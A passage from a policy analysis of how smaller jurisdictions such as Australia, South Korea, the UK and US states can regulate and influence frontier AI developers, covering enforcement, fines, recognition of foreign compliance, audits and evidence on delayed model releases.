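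The representative gives the ministry a person in its own country who can receive questions and orders. Without one, a small regulator might spend months finding out which foreign subsidiary is responsible and how to serve documents on it. In the Medicare case, officials could have questioned a representative in Australia as soon as they read OpenAI's email. The EU's authorised representatives serve a similar purpose.

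But a representative may be just a local law firm. It may not know what happened during a training run in California, and it needn't hold any of the developer's money. The arrangement therefore helps more with starting a case than with collecting a fine.

#### Fines and the grace period

The ministry can demand documents, investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. Article 43 allows administrative fines of up to 30 million won (about €21,000) for failing to tell users about certain uses of AI, failing to appoint a representative or ignoring the ministry's orders. A developer that neglects its safety duties under Article 32 therefore faces a fine only if it also disobeys an order to correct the problem.

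The maximum fine under the Korean Act, €21,000, equals about half a minute of revenue for a company that takes in €20 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company is nearly 30,000 times as much. The Korean government also announced a grace period of at least a year from the Act's start, during which it would not impose fines and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations.

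South Korea therefore has most of the legal mechanisms on Australia's list, but its penalties are very weak. The law is too new, and its grace period too generous, to show whether a foreign frontier developer would obey a ministry order.

### What happened when regulators pursued Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine that identifies people from a picture. It sells mainly to police forces and other government agencies. The cases against it concern privacy law, not AI model rules, but they show what a foreign company can do when a regulator has a clear complaint and few ways to put pressure on the company.

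The UK Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. In October 2023, a tribunal cancelled both on appeal, concluding that the regulator had no jurisdiction. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, which would normally bring a foreign company under UK data protection law. But by then Clearview served only law enforcement and security agencies outside the UK, and the tribunal held that the law did not cover the activities of foreign governments.

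The regulator appealed in turn, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal decided that the law did apply and that a private company was not exempt just because its customers were foreign states. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider Clearview's other objections. By then, the parties had spent more than three years arguing mainly about whether the regulator could bring the case.

Australia's privacy regulator had fewer problems with jurisdiction but still struggled to enforce its decision against Clearview. In October 2021, it found that the company had collected Australians' facial images without consent. It ordered Clearview to stop and to destroy the images it held, but did not impose a fine. Clearview argued that it did not carry on business in Australia. A tribunal rejected this in May 2023, partly because the company gathered images from servers in Australia, and Clearview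 dropped its challenge a few months later. In August 2024, the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that she would take no further action, although the order remained in force. She pointed out that Clearview had already faced investigations in several countries and a class action in the United States, and the regulator spent no more of its limited resources on enforcement.

Larger markets have had trouble enforcing their rules against Clearview too. Control over access to a large market gives a regulator little power over a company that doesn't sell there. France's data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and demanded another €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

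The Clearview cases probably make enforcement look harder than it would be against a frontier developer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have customers in Britain and Australia whom they want to keep, and they would struggle to argue that they do no business there. The cases are a better guide to disputes about unreleased models or developers that have left the market. They also suggest that Australia should define what it means to "operate" in the country and state whether a company that does so is responsible for all its models, including experimental ones. Otherwise, the regulator's first case could turn into a long argument about jurisdiction.

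### Assets, contracts and market access

A regulator that can't collect a fine in California can look for something the developer values closer to home.

The most obvious way to collect a fine is for a court to order the seizure of the developer's local property, such as equipment or money in a bank. OpenAI, for example, is involved in building a very large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). But a developer may only rent the computers, or hold its assets through a local subsidiary that is legally separate from the company that broke the law. A statute can reduce this problem by making the subsidiary liable as well, or by requiring the developer to deposit money before it starts selling.

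Australia also wants AI companies to train models in the country. Information Age reports that the government believes this would give the authorities more "access and influence". But a government that has promised jobs and data centres may hesitate to punish the company that is supposed to provide them.

Government contracts are quicker to use because they don't require a new statute or a foreign court. A health department that buys a chatbot can require the supplier to report incidents within a day, keep logs and allow inspections, and it can end the contract if the supplier refuses. That threat is weak if the supplier has little business to lose or if officials can't do their work without the product. A contract also doesn't normally protect people who are not parties to it. For example, Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer in the Medicare case.

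Most frontier developers have more to lose from a restriction on sales. Italy's data protection authority used this kind of pressure in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy information, an age check for Italian users and a form for people in the EU to object to their data being used for training. The authority got these changes without having to collect any money, but Italy is much larger than most followers and was applying EU law, so a small country can't count on the same response.

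A hypothetical example shows why the type of sanction matters. Suppose a rule costs a developer €5 million a year to follow and the fine for ignoring it is €40 million. If the regulator has a 20 percent chance of proving a breach and a 50 percent chance of collecting the fine, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × €40 million, or €4 million. A developer that cares only about money would ignore the rule. Suppose the regulator can also suspend sales for a month, which would cost the developer €10 million. A suspension doesn't have to be collected, so it adds 0.2 × €10 million, or €2 million, to the expected penalty. The total is then €6 million, so complying is cheaper.

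A suspension also hurts local customers, and the developer may respond by leaving the market. A regulator is therefore unlikely to suspend a developer over a late report. Smaller measures, such as a ban on signing up new customers until the developer answers a question, would be more credible threats.

### Whether such laws are only symbolic

Sceptics can point out that South Korea's largest fine is trivial for a frontier developer, and that Australia's privacy regulator gave up pursuing a company much smaller than OpenAI. Qualified staff are also scarce. After the November announcement, Prins Ralston, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the government's plan provided for people to carry out the rules. A law without those people might even do harm, if the public and other agencies assume that someone is checking the developers' work.

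A formal power matters even if the government seldom uses it, because it makes companies answerable to that government. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify the government of a breach, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Under a reporting law, a developer that stays silent about a breach breaks the law, and its lawyers have to explain this risk to its managers. Even if the fine is small, a finding that the developer broke the law can also help investors, victims who sue and regulators in larger markets.

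OpenAI's report to the European Commission about the German wiki partly supports this reply. But OpenAI's strategy chief also answered questions from the Australian inquiry, although no Australian AI regulator could punish the company. Much of the cooperation that formal powers appear to produce may come from companies' wish to avoid public embarrassment and win future business.

How much a weak penalty matters also depends on what the law requires. Sending a notice or handing over existing test results costs a developer little, so even a modest fine and some bad publicity may be enough to get it to comply. Delaying a profitable release for further tests could cost far more than any fine a small country is likely to collect. Australia's proposal includes both kinds of duty. Its regulator can probably enforce the duty to report incidents with a small staff and a firm deadline. To enforce the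 duty to manage serious risks, it would need penalties that rise with the developer's revenue and enough experts to recognise a breach.

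## Whether a local law gives a small jurisdiction influence

A country whose fines are too small to worry a frontier developer may still want its own law in the hope of gaining influence. That influence could be over what developers do with their models, how the EU or California writes and applies its rules, or which rules other countries adopt. A law may give the country substantial influence over one of these and almost none over another.

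### Influence over developers

The UK has more influence over developers than most countries, and it gained that influence by agreement. In 2026, its AI Security Institute tested models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, although it had no legal right to access them.

Testing makes a model safer only if the developer acts on the results. The clearest public examples of developers doing so come from 2025. OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of those weaknesses. Anthropic said it had redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a way around them that worked for many kinds of request. These accounts come from the companies, which benefit from appearing cooperative. Still, fixes like these can reach users in every country, and the UK obtained them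 without a statute.

The institute also tells ministers what it has learned. In a November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, it warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. A government that relied on developers' published documents would find it harder to reach such a judgement independently.

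However, the institute cannot demand a model, delay its release or order a developer to fix a flaw. When it gets access also depends on the US government. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that a US executive order of June 2026 provided for a voluntary preview of certain advanced models, in which the US government would see them before any "trusted partner". Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the September request to withhold new models from the institute came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The aim was to secure American systems first, and a US official explained the order of access by saying, "Because they're American companies".

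The UK recovered its access through diplomacy. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes AI minister Kanishka Narayan crediting talks at the UN and a meeting of leading developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, citing The Telegraph, reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

A British law might have given the institute a stronger claim, but the lack of one does not explain why the US came first. US government testing also depends on agreements with developers, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) shows. The US has an advantage because the companies are American, while the UK benefits from having skilled testers whose findings the companies can use. A country without such testers would probably get less from a similar agreement.

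Smaller countries may be able to use some of this capacity. 10 Downing Street says Burnham is opening up the institute's expertise to other countries to help make frontier models safe. A country with neither a law nor a testing institute could then get better information about the models its residents use, but it would depend on the UK as well as on the developers.

A government's talks with developers can appear to achieve more than they do. Burnham spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 28 November. Two days later, Amodei said the company was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. AP reports both events without linking them, and Anthropic may well have made the decision for its own reasons.

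The best argument for a statute is that it would cover developers that have no interest in the institute's advice, provided the government could enforce it. Voluntary agreements cover only the developers that sign them, and those may be the ones that already take testing seriously.

### Influence over the larger markets' rules

According to the theory of the Brussels effect, rules made in the EU spread to other countries. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes an alternative called experimentalist governance. When nobody knows which rules will work, governments try their own approaches, watch each other's results and copy what seems useful. No government is in charge, and the EU and other governments learn from each other. If this is right, a small country with useful results could influence the EU despite its small market.

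The study points out that the EU's AI Act leaves many standards for others to write, and that the people who write them bring knowledge and experience from outside the EU. The study appeared in August 2025, too early to test its theory. Its prediction of a fragmented market fits applications better than frontier models, which a handful of companies develop, but its point about outside participation also holds for the rules on frontier models.

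#### Standards, codes and consultations

European technical standards come mainly from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. The British Standards Institution remained a member after Brexit, so British experts can still help draft standards. They have less say in the final decision, because a 2022 EU regulation allows only bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area to cast the main votes on standards the Commission requests. Countries outside both organisations, such as Australia, can work through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), since CEN and CENELEC often adopt its standards.

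For now, these standards matter mostly for high-risk systems. The Act lets developers of general-purpose models rely on the code of practice until a suitable European standard exists, so a country concerned about frontier models had more to gain from contributing to the code than to the standards.

That process was open to outsiders, and nearly a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, could comment on drafts. Some of the experts who led the work also came from outside the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired one of the groups on safety, and its vice-chairs included Nitarshan Rajkumar, a former adviser to the UK government who had helped to found its AI institute. They took part as independent experts, not as representatives of their governments, but a country that trains such people has a better chance of getting its ideas into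 the text.

The Commission also consulted the public on its guidelines for general-purpose models. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2025 forum post aimed at AI safety researchers, encouraged people outside the EU to reply, since anyone with relevant expertise could. The Commission was then proposing to presume that a model was general-purpose if its training used more than 10^22 operations. The final guidelines raised this threshold tenfold, to 10^23. The Commission was evidently willing to change its draft, but we can't tell from this whose comments persuaded it.

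Meyers doubted that the UK needed to copy the EU's model rules and advised it to use these routes to influence EU standards and the code. The advice is easy to follow, and none of the routes requires a similar law at home.

California is less open to foreign governments, but they have a way to influence its law too. From 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year whether the law's definitions of frontier models and developers need updating. The department must consider international standards and comments from interested parties, including government bodies. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass.

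#### Setting a practice before the larger market legislates

The UK and South Korea had some success by acting before the larger markets did, though neither had a frontier AI law at the time. At the summit they hosted in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic had already done in 2023. By the end of September 2025, the EU's code asked its signatories for such a framework, and California had made one compulsory for large developers. The EU and California might have adopted the idea without the summit, but the two hosts helped turn one company's practice into an industry commitment.

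This record is hard to reconcile with Centre Think Tank's warning that the UK will lose its say in global norms unless it legislates. Copying the EU Act might please EU officials, but it would not teach them anything or give the UK a seat at any meeting where the EU decides its rules.

#### Norway's position

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), a treaty arrangement that extends the EU's single market to them in return for adopting its rules. They have no vote in the European Parliament or the Council, the two bodies that pass EU laws. They do have formal access to the drafting stage, because the treaty requires the European Commission to seek advice from their experts, as it does from experts in the member states.

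A new EU law binds Norway and the other EEA states outside the EU only after a joint committee of the two sides adds it to the EEA Agreement. These states can refuse, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the agreement, and Norway has never carried a refusal through. In June 2025, the Norwegian government published a draft law to implement the AI Act and said it wanted the law to take effect in the summer of 2026. The changes the EU made to the Act in July 2026 must go through the same procedure.

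Norway therefore has to accept rules it cannot vote on, but it can advise on them early. If a country such as Australia chose to copy the Act, it could repeal its copy at any time, but it would gain no right to be consulted. Norway's access comes from a treaty, and an Australian statute cannot create the same right.

#### What a working regulator could contribute

A local law could still bring influence indirectly, through the people it trains and the evidence it produces. Voluntary tests show how models behave, but they reveal much less about how companies respond to legal duties, such as whether they report on time, how they interpret a vague definition, or which documents prove useful in an investigation. The Commission is new to enforcement and needs this knowledge too.

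Suppose an Australian regulator received 50 incident reports in a year and found that ten helped it close a security hole, while the rest contained nothing new. It could show the Commission which parts of its definition of an incident had produced useful reports. Officials drafting the next version of the EU code would have more reason to listen to that regulator than to a government that had only passed a law.

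This benefit takes years and comes from applying the law, so a country that legislates without hiring enough staff to do that will not gain it. South Korea's long grace period, for example, limits what its ministry can learn about enforcement. The benefit is larger if the local rule differs usefully from the EU's, because an exact copy mostly produces evidence that the EU can collect for itself.

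### Influence over other countries

Supporters of early legislation often argue that a small country can set an example. The best recent case is Australia, whose parliament passed a law in November 2024 requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. At least seven other countries took steps towards an age limit in the 16 months after the law passed.

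| Date | Country | Step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | New Zealand | A member of parliament from the main governing party proposes a limit of 16, with the prime minister's support |
| November 2025 | Denmark | The government and other parties agree on a limit of 15, with parents able to allow access from 13 |
| November 2025 | Malaysia | The government says it will bar under-16s from 2026 |
| January 2026 | United Kingdom | The government announces a consultation on a limit |
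| January 2026 | France | The lower house of parliament votes for a limit of 15 |
| February 2026 | Spain | The prime minister announces a limit of 16 |
| March 2026 | Indonesia | The government begins restricting under-16s' accounts on platforms it considers high-risk |

How many countries have followed depends on what counts as following. By the end of March 2026, seven had proposed, debated or adopted a limit, but of the seven only Indonesia had begun to apply one.

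It is also unclear how many of them acted because of Australia. France had passed a law in 2023 requiring parental consent for under-15s, and Florida had banned accounts for under-14s in March 2024. Parents and politicians in many countries were worried about the same platforms at the same time. Some of these governments would probably have acted without Australia's example, though perhaps later or with weaker rules.

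But Australia did get the attention of a much larger market. In September 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she was watching how Australia put its policy into practice. In January 2026, Australia's online safety regulator reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows other governments that large foreign companies will act on such a rule in a country of Australia's size, which a speech or a voluntary code could not have shown. The figure does not establish that children were better off, since some may have opened new accounts or moved to other services.

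The example applies only partly to frontier AI. An age limit is easy for voters to understand and for another parliament to copy, and a platform can apply it in one country without changing its service elsewhere. Rules on how to assess catastrophic risk are harder to explain and need specialists to enforce. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* similarly argues that the EU Act's clear prohibitions are easier for other countries to copy than its open-ended procedures.

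Australia was also the first country to set a national limit of this kind, whereas the EU and California already have model rules. A country that copies those rules now cannot set an example in the same way, but it could with a rule they lack, such as a duty to report any intrusion by an AI model into a local computer system, even a harmless one. Australia's planned duties might include something like this, but other governments cannot judge how well it works until it is in force.

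#### Acting jointly

Countries can also try to influence others without legislating first. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal on the most advanced AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries by the next day.

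The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

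A small state can easily join such a call. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave his reason for joining, which was that "effective safeguards will require international cooperation" because the risks cross borders. Singapore didn't need a frontier AI law to sign, and its signature appeared beside Germany's and the Commission's.

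The organisers kept the text broad to attract more countries. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), they chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause in AI development. Stubb preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but he left the body's form open because some governments distrust the UN. He hoped the US and China would eventually join.

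Neither had signed at the launch, nor had the UK or France. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, announced two months later, shares some of the initiative's aims. The signatories may have helped put these ideas on the agenda, but many other people were already calling for them.

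In November, developers signed a separate declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety, which France's president, Emmanuel Macron, led. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined and promised mechanisms for shutting models down. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

The same objection applies to the September call for "mandatory" testing, which cannot be enforced. Ten of the 20 countries at its launch belong to the EU or the EEA, where the AI Act already requires developers to evaluate the most capable models, or is due to. The other ten, which include Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, would need their own laws or a binding treaty. Australia announced its planned duties for frontier developers seven weeks after signing.

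## When copying a larger market's rules costs little

A country that wants enforceable model rules can copy the EU's or California's instead of writing its own, and copying appears to have few drawbacks. In 2024, Meyers wrote that even if the EU's rules on the most powerful models hurt innovation, there was "at least not too much harm in the UK following suit", because developers might follow those rules worldwide anyway.

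That argument covers the cost of making the models comply. A copied law can also create costs that worldwide compliance does not remove:

- *Paperwork and audits*: developers send the same information to another authority, perhaps in another format, or pay for another audit.
- *Conflicting definitions*: an event may count as an incident in one place and not in another, so lawyers have to check each case twice.
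- *Delayed releases*: a developer that is unsure about the local law may launch late or stay away, and local businesses go without the model.
- *Local developers*: a company that sells only at home has never had to meet the larger market's rules, so it bears the full cost of the copy.
- *Public spending*: the government has to pay for a regulator.

Whether these costs stay small depends mainly on six conditions.

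| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Developers already comply worldwide | They have to do new safety work or build a local version |
| The local law covers no more companies or models than the original | Companies that the larger market leaves alone face new duties |
| The follower accepts compliance abroad | Developers prepare a second set of documents and pay for a second audit |
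| Developers don't need local approval before a release | New models wait for a small regulator |
| The follower updates its text when the original changes | Two versions of the same rule apply at once |
| The original is worth copying | The follower imports its mistakes |

Public spending depends only partly on these conditions. A regulator that accepts foreign documents needs fewer staff, but it still needs people who can read them.

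### Higher and clearer thresholds

Meyers advised the UK to set a higher and clearer threshold than the EU's. The EU's method for deciding which models face its strictest duties is complex, and the Commission has broad discretion, which makes it hard for developers to plan. Meyers also thought the EU's threshold could capture many existing models, while the UK government had promised to regulate only a handful.

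He warned that the UK might otherwise regulate more models than the EU, for example by turning the EU's 10^25 presumption into a fixed rule. If the Commission then agreed with a developer that a model above 10^25 was not especially capable, the extra duties would apply to that model in the UK but not in the EU.

A threshold of 10^26 operations would avoid this problem. People in the UK would lose little protection from models between the two thresholds, as long as the developers applied the EU's rules everywhere. But the UK government would have no right to hear about incidents involving those models.

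The threshold also determines how many local companies the law affects. According to Meyers, about 3,000 companies were developing AI in the UK, with combined revenue of £10 billion a year. Their average revenue was about £3.3 million, far below the $500 million at which California's heavier duties begin, so almost all of them would be exempt if the UK copied those duties. Copying the EU's lower tier, which starts at 10^23 operations, could bring many more of them under the law, including some with no European customers.

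A fixed number is clear, but it goes out of date. If California's legislature updates SB 53's definitions after one of the state's yearly reviews, any state or country that copied the old ones will have to amend its own law to keep up. A smaller jurisdiction could instead refer to the larger market's law "as amended from time to time". That would keep its rules current, but a foreign legislature could then change them without the local parliament voting. Letting a minister adopt each update by regulation is a reasonable compromise.

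Even identical texts can drift apart, as British and EU data protection law have, because regulators and courts interpret them separately.

### Recognition of compliance elsewhere

Recognition means a government treats compliance with another jurisdiction's law as compliance with its own. Meyers suggested that the UK could treat any company that meets EU technical standards as compliant with a UK law on AI. He noted that 81 percent of the standards from CENELEC, one of the EU's standards bodies, are identical to international ones.

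Until the EU has a suitable standard for general-purpose models, a UK recognition clause would have to rely on the EU's code of practice. It would also need another route for companies such as Meta that have not signed the code.

#### California's clause and New York's improvement

SB 53 contains an example of recognition, though only for federal rules. Under AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares to the office that it will follow the designated federal rules can comply with California's reporting rules by meeting them. If it then breaks the federal rules, it also violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation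 if the federal rules stop meeting the conditions.

The clause covers only the reporting duties, so a developer that uses it still has to publish a safety framework and model reports under California law. A report to the European Commission or to New York does not satisfy the reporting duties.

California would keep its power to punish a large developer, but it could stop receiving incident reports, because the federal rules do not have to require developers to report to the state. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* avoids this problem by requiring a developer that relies on federal reporting rules to send New York a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the original to the federal authorities.

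A small country could use the same method with the EU. The developer would send the same report to both the EU and the country, so the extra work would be minimal. The country would still not receive reports of events that the EU's definition leaves out, which probably include the Medicare intrusion.

#### Wider forms of recognition

Illinois goes further than California because compliance with a designated federal regime can satisfy the whole of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), to the extent that the federal regime covers the same ground. Illinois is also stricter than California because the federal regime must require independent audits. Illinois doesn't require copies of the federal reports.

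A different Illinois bill is an example of very generous recognition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for certain catastrophic harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each model. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could meet these conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. The bill would also accept compliance with another state's similar law.

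The Illinois bill would cost developers little, but the state would get very little from it. It doesn't require developers to report incidents to the state. A developer could satisfy the EU condition by promising to follow the code, and the bill specifies no consequence for breaking that promise.

#### Evaluation through other countries' institutes

A smaller jurisdiction can also recognize tests done elsewhere. Piper Alderman reports that the Australian parliamentary committee wants evaluators embedded in the developers. The committee suggested that AI safety institutes and similar bodies in other countries could do this work at companies that train their models outside Australia. One evaluator in London or San Francisco might then examine a model on behalf of several governments.

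This would save Australia from competing for scarce experts, and it would save developers from giving access to a separate team from each country. It would also limit how many people can see sensitive systems. The committee also recommends early access for Australian agencies when companies train frontier models in Australia.

This approach would make Australia depend on access that other governments can interrupt, as the UK's institute found in September 2026. An Australian law that accepts partner institutes' tests therefore needs a fallback, such as a right for the regulator to order its own evaluation if no partner has tested the model or the partner that tested it won't share its findings. Partners may also not test for the risks that matter most to Australia.

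### What New York and Illinois copied and added

New York and Illinois provide the best test of low-cost copying because both use much of California's text. New York began with different rules. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original RAISE Act required annual safety reviews, allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, and defined large developers by computation. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original article with one much closer to California's SB 53.

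Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties under the Illinois law start a year later.

| Clause | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk and critical safety incident | Defined in the statute | Same definitions | Same definitions |
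| Safety framework | Ten topics | Same topics, described "in detail" | Same topics, from 2028 |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, to two state authorities |
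| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None in the Act | Yes, with reports to the state agency also covered |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

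Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws use the same "core regulatory template". Kodama and Chen left New York's RAISE Act out of most of their guide for laboratory staff because it was so similar to California's SB 53. A developer can use essentially the same framework and model reports in all three states.

New York's amended RAISE Act differs from California's law mostly in procedure. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert, concludes that New York has created "another unique state standard", partly because of the 72-hour deadline. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from another law firm, Morrison Foerster, says the amendment may make it somewhat easier to comply in several states. Both can be right, since New York adopted California's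 definitions but kept a faster deadline.

#### The 72-hour deadline

A developer that has to report an incident in California, New York and Illinois will probably work to the shortest deadline. The reporting periods in New York and Illinois can also start earlier, because they begin once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, while California's begins when the incident is discovered.

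Meeting a three-day reporting deadline should not be expensive. The report needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and the developer can amend it later. Developers that signed the EU's code already need a process for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. The main risk is that companies with three days to decide whether an event qualifies will report more events that turn out to be unimportant, or spend the first days of a crisis on legal analysis.

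#### Registration and fees

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company's owners, offices and contact people. Both states can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a proper filing, or $365,000 for a full year.

Registration is formally a condition of doing business, but neither law provides for the state to review a new model before release. The fee also spares taxpayers most of the regulator's cost. In an invented example, if New York's office cost $10 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1.25 million. That is 0.25 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. At costs like these, a small jurisdiction can charge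 a few large companies for a specialised office without hurting them much.

New York's office can also write rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements. That power could help the state keep up with changes elsewhere, but it could also make its rules differ more from California's.

#### Illinois's audits

The independent audit is the largest addition. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with Illinois's rules on frameworks, model reports and related disclosures. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict copying and note-taking.

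The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The law does not require the auditor to test the model itself, so an audit could find that a developer had fully followed a weak framework.

An audit takes far more staff time than a notice. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to check that their existing California and New York documents are up to date, but to start identifying potential auditors before 2028. Few people know enough about frontier model safety to do these audits, and many of them work for the developers.

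Other jurisdictions benefit from Illinois's audit without passing a similar law, because anyone can read the published report. The report could help California's Attorney General enforce SB 53, for example, since a developer that breaks its own framework also violates that law.

The cost would grow quickly if other jurisdictions added their own audit requirements. DLA Piper (2026) noted in July that Illinois had the only AI law in the US that required audits, but that a draft federal bill would have the government license organisations to audit large frontier developers. A new Virginia law directs officials to study a similar system. Illinois would accept equivalent federal audits, but its law doesn't provide for accepting another state's.

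### Evidence on delayed releases

A late model release could harm a small country more than the paperwork would. The best data on such delays comes from a GovAI study, which identifies data protection law, not the AI Act, as the main obstacle to prompt release. The UK never had to wait for the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by ability. The EU had to wait for the web app of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, in 2024, before the AI Act came into force.

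Business surveys are much more negative. ACT | The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs* found that 60 percent of small technology companies in the EU and UK had faced delayed access to frontier models. Among developers, 58 percent said regulation had delayed their own launches. The association estimated that delays cost each company an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year.

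These figures come from a trade association that wants American lawmakers to avoid similar rules. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of the association's funding. Apple has had disputes with EU regulators, and DW reported that in June 2024 it delayed three AI features in the EU, citing uncertainty over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

The survey also can't isolate the effect of the EU's model rules, because its questions covered delays in general and its results combine answers from the EU and the UK, which has no AI Act. Its 60 percent figure is compatible with GovAI's finding that 11 percent of releases were late or missing in the EU, since one late release of a popular model can affect thousands of companies. Companies reported what they believed had caused their delays, and they may not know why a supplier launched late.

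The harm was uneven among the developers surveyed. According to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small companies had removed or downgraded features to comply, largely because of data handling and safety checks, but 60 percent had made no such changes.

CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, promoted another study with similar limits. The firm DutchBasecamp surveyed 155 European startup founders about postponed launches, lost customers and markets they had not entered. The study covered the EU's digital rules as a whole, so it provides little evidence about the few rules that apply to frontier developers.

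Companies have also left markets altogether. In FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere* (2026), two lawyers argue that heavy local regulation drives AI business elsewhere. They mention that OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, withdrew from the EU and the UK, citing regulatory risk. The EU's AI Act cannot fully explain that withdrawal, because it does not apply in the UK. OpenEvidence also sells a medical product, which raises legal questions that a general-purpose model does not.

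Based on this evidence, a smaller jurisdiction has good reason to worry about unclear data protection law and about rules that a company must satisfy before launch. The evidence is much less relevant to a copy of SB 53, under which a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model. No study has yet measured how a copied model law affects releases, and New York's and Illinois's laws are too new to have had an effect.

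### Meta's removal of news in Canada

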